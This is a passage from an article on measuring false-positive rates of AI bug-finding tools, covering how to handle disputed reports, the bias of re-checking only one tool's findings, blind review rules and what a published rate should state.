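Statisticians can add a term for the correlation between two tests, but each extra term requires another tool or another set of targets. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which models with different assumptions about this correlation all fitted the data well but gave different error rates. Pairing an AI tool with a fuzzer would make shared false alarms less likely, though both may miss the same hard-to-reach flaws. Most evaluators can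 more easily defend a plain range over *d* than a single figure from a model they can't check.

### Relabel, remove or judge separately

Evaluators can also investigate the reports. When a tool reports a vulnerability in a supposedly clean target and the report may be true, evaluators have three main options. The example of 100 reports, 40 of them true, shows how these options differ.

They can relabel the 40 targets as vulnerable. That leaves 60 false reports on 960 targets, or 6.3%, which is close to the true rate. But if they also count the 40 as successes, the tool gets a perfect score on them, because only targets it had reported were relabeled. It actually found 40 of the 50 hidden flaws.

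Removing the 40 targets gives the same false-positive rate without the undeserved successes. Removing targets that are merely disputed, as AWS does with its benchmark samples, is risky. If reviewers can't agree on 20 of the 60 false reports and evaluators drop those targets too, the rate falls to 40 out of 940, or 4.3%. The dropped targets are likely to be the hardest safe code in the set.

Judging separately means keeping the original labels and the original count, then publishing the verdicts beside them. Here the evaluators would report an observed rate of 10% and add that, of the 100 reports, 40 were judged true, 40 were judged false and 20 remained undecided. The false-positive rate is between 4.3% and 6.3%, depending on the undecided cases. This is the most informative option, and medical researchers already do something similar. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection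 Panel* describes follow-up tests on samples where a new test for joint infections disagreed with the comparison method, but keeps those results out of the performance figures.

### The bias in re-examining only one tool's reports

All three options give a wrong false-positive rate if people check only the reports from the tool under test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against the equivalent practice in medical testing, which is retesting only the patients on whom a new test and an imperfect older test disagree.

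In its example, the two tests disagree on nine of 220 patients. Retesting those nine and correcting the older test's mistakes raises the agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. In the corrected table, the new test detects 45 of 46 cases (98%), but it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%). Both tests had missed the same six patients, and nobody retested them because the tests agreed.

When a tool reports nothing on a target labeled clean, the tool and the label agree. Checking only the reports can therefore lower the observed false-positive rate but never raise it. If a set had no hidden flaws and a tool wrongly reported 100 of its 1,000 targets, a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would accept about 50 of the reports as real flaws. Removing those targets from the clean set would lower the rate from 10% to 5.3% (50 of 950), even though the review was random.

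The practice also distorts comparisons. Suppose tools A and B both have the 80% and 6.3% rates from the first example and make their errors independently. Evaluators check A's reports, relabel the 40 flawed targets it found, and then score both tools on the new labels.

| | True value for both tools | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 6.3% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Share of hidden flaws reported | 80% | 100% | 80% |

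B also found eight flaws that A missed, but the evaluators count those as false reports because nobody checked them. A vendor that corrects a benchmark with its own product's findings gains this advantage over every competitor, even if each correction is right.

### Rules for checking surprising reports

The remedy is to set the review rules before running any tool. They should specify the threat model, the evidence needed to count a report as true, the time reviewers may spend on each report, and how to count undecided cases. Reviewers should then judge the reports from every compared tool without knowing which tool produced each report or how the target is labelled.

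Using a language model as the judge reintroduces the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that model judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. A judge that mistakenly treats negative lengths as possible will confirm every report that makes the same mistake. Evaluators can measure these errors by mixing in reports already known to be true or false.

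Evaluators also have to check targets that no tool reported. In the first example, the tool reported nothing in 900 targets, ten of which have a flaw. If the evaluators checked 90 of these at random, they would find about one flawed target, which suggests about ten among the 900. They could then estimate that the whole set contains 50 flawed targets and that the tool found 80% of them.

One flaw in 90 gives only a rough estimate, since the true number among the 900 could be as high as about 47. At 47, the false-positive rate would rise only from 6.3% to 6.6%, but the tool's estimated success rate on hidden flaws would drop from 80% to 46%. Reviewers are also more likely to miss a flaw when they have no report to guide them. Attaching invented reports to some of the unreported targets would give reviewers something specific to check and would conceal which targets the tool had reported.

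### What a published rate should state

The FDA's guidance asks for results as fractions as well as percentages, with 95% confidence intervals and an account of every result left out. For AI bug-finding systems, a published false-positive rate needs at least the following:

- the number of clean targets reported and the number tested, with a 95% interval that allows for targets from the same project and repeated runs
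- the exact version of each target, the flaw it is supposed to lack, the reason for believing so and the date of the last check
- the threat model, and whether the system received it
- the version of the system, its prompt, the number of attempts and any validator that filtered its reports
- the share of vulnerable targets that the same set-up reported
- the number of surprising reports judged true, false and undecided, who judged them, and the rate before and after
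- the number of unreported targets that people checked, and what they found
- the assumed range for *d*, and the false-positive rate at each end of it
- the number of targets dropped because of crashes, time limits or disputes
- who ran the test, and what they sell.
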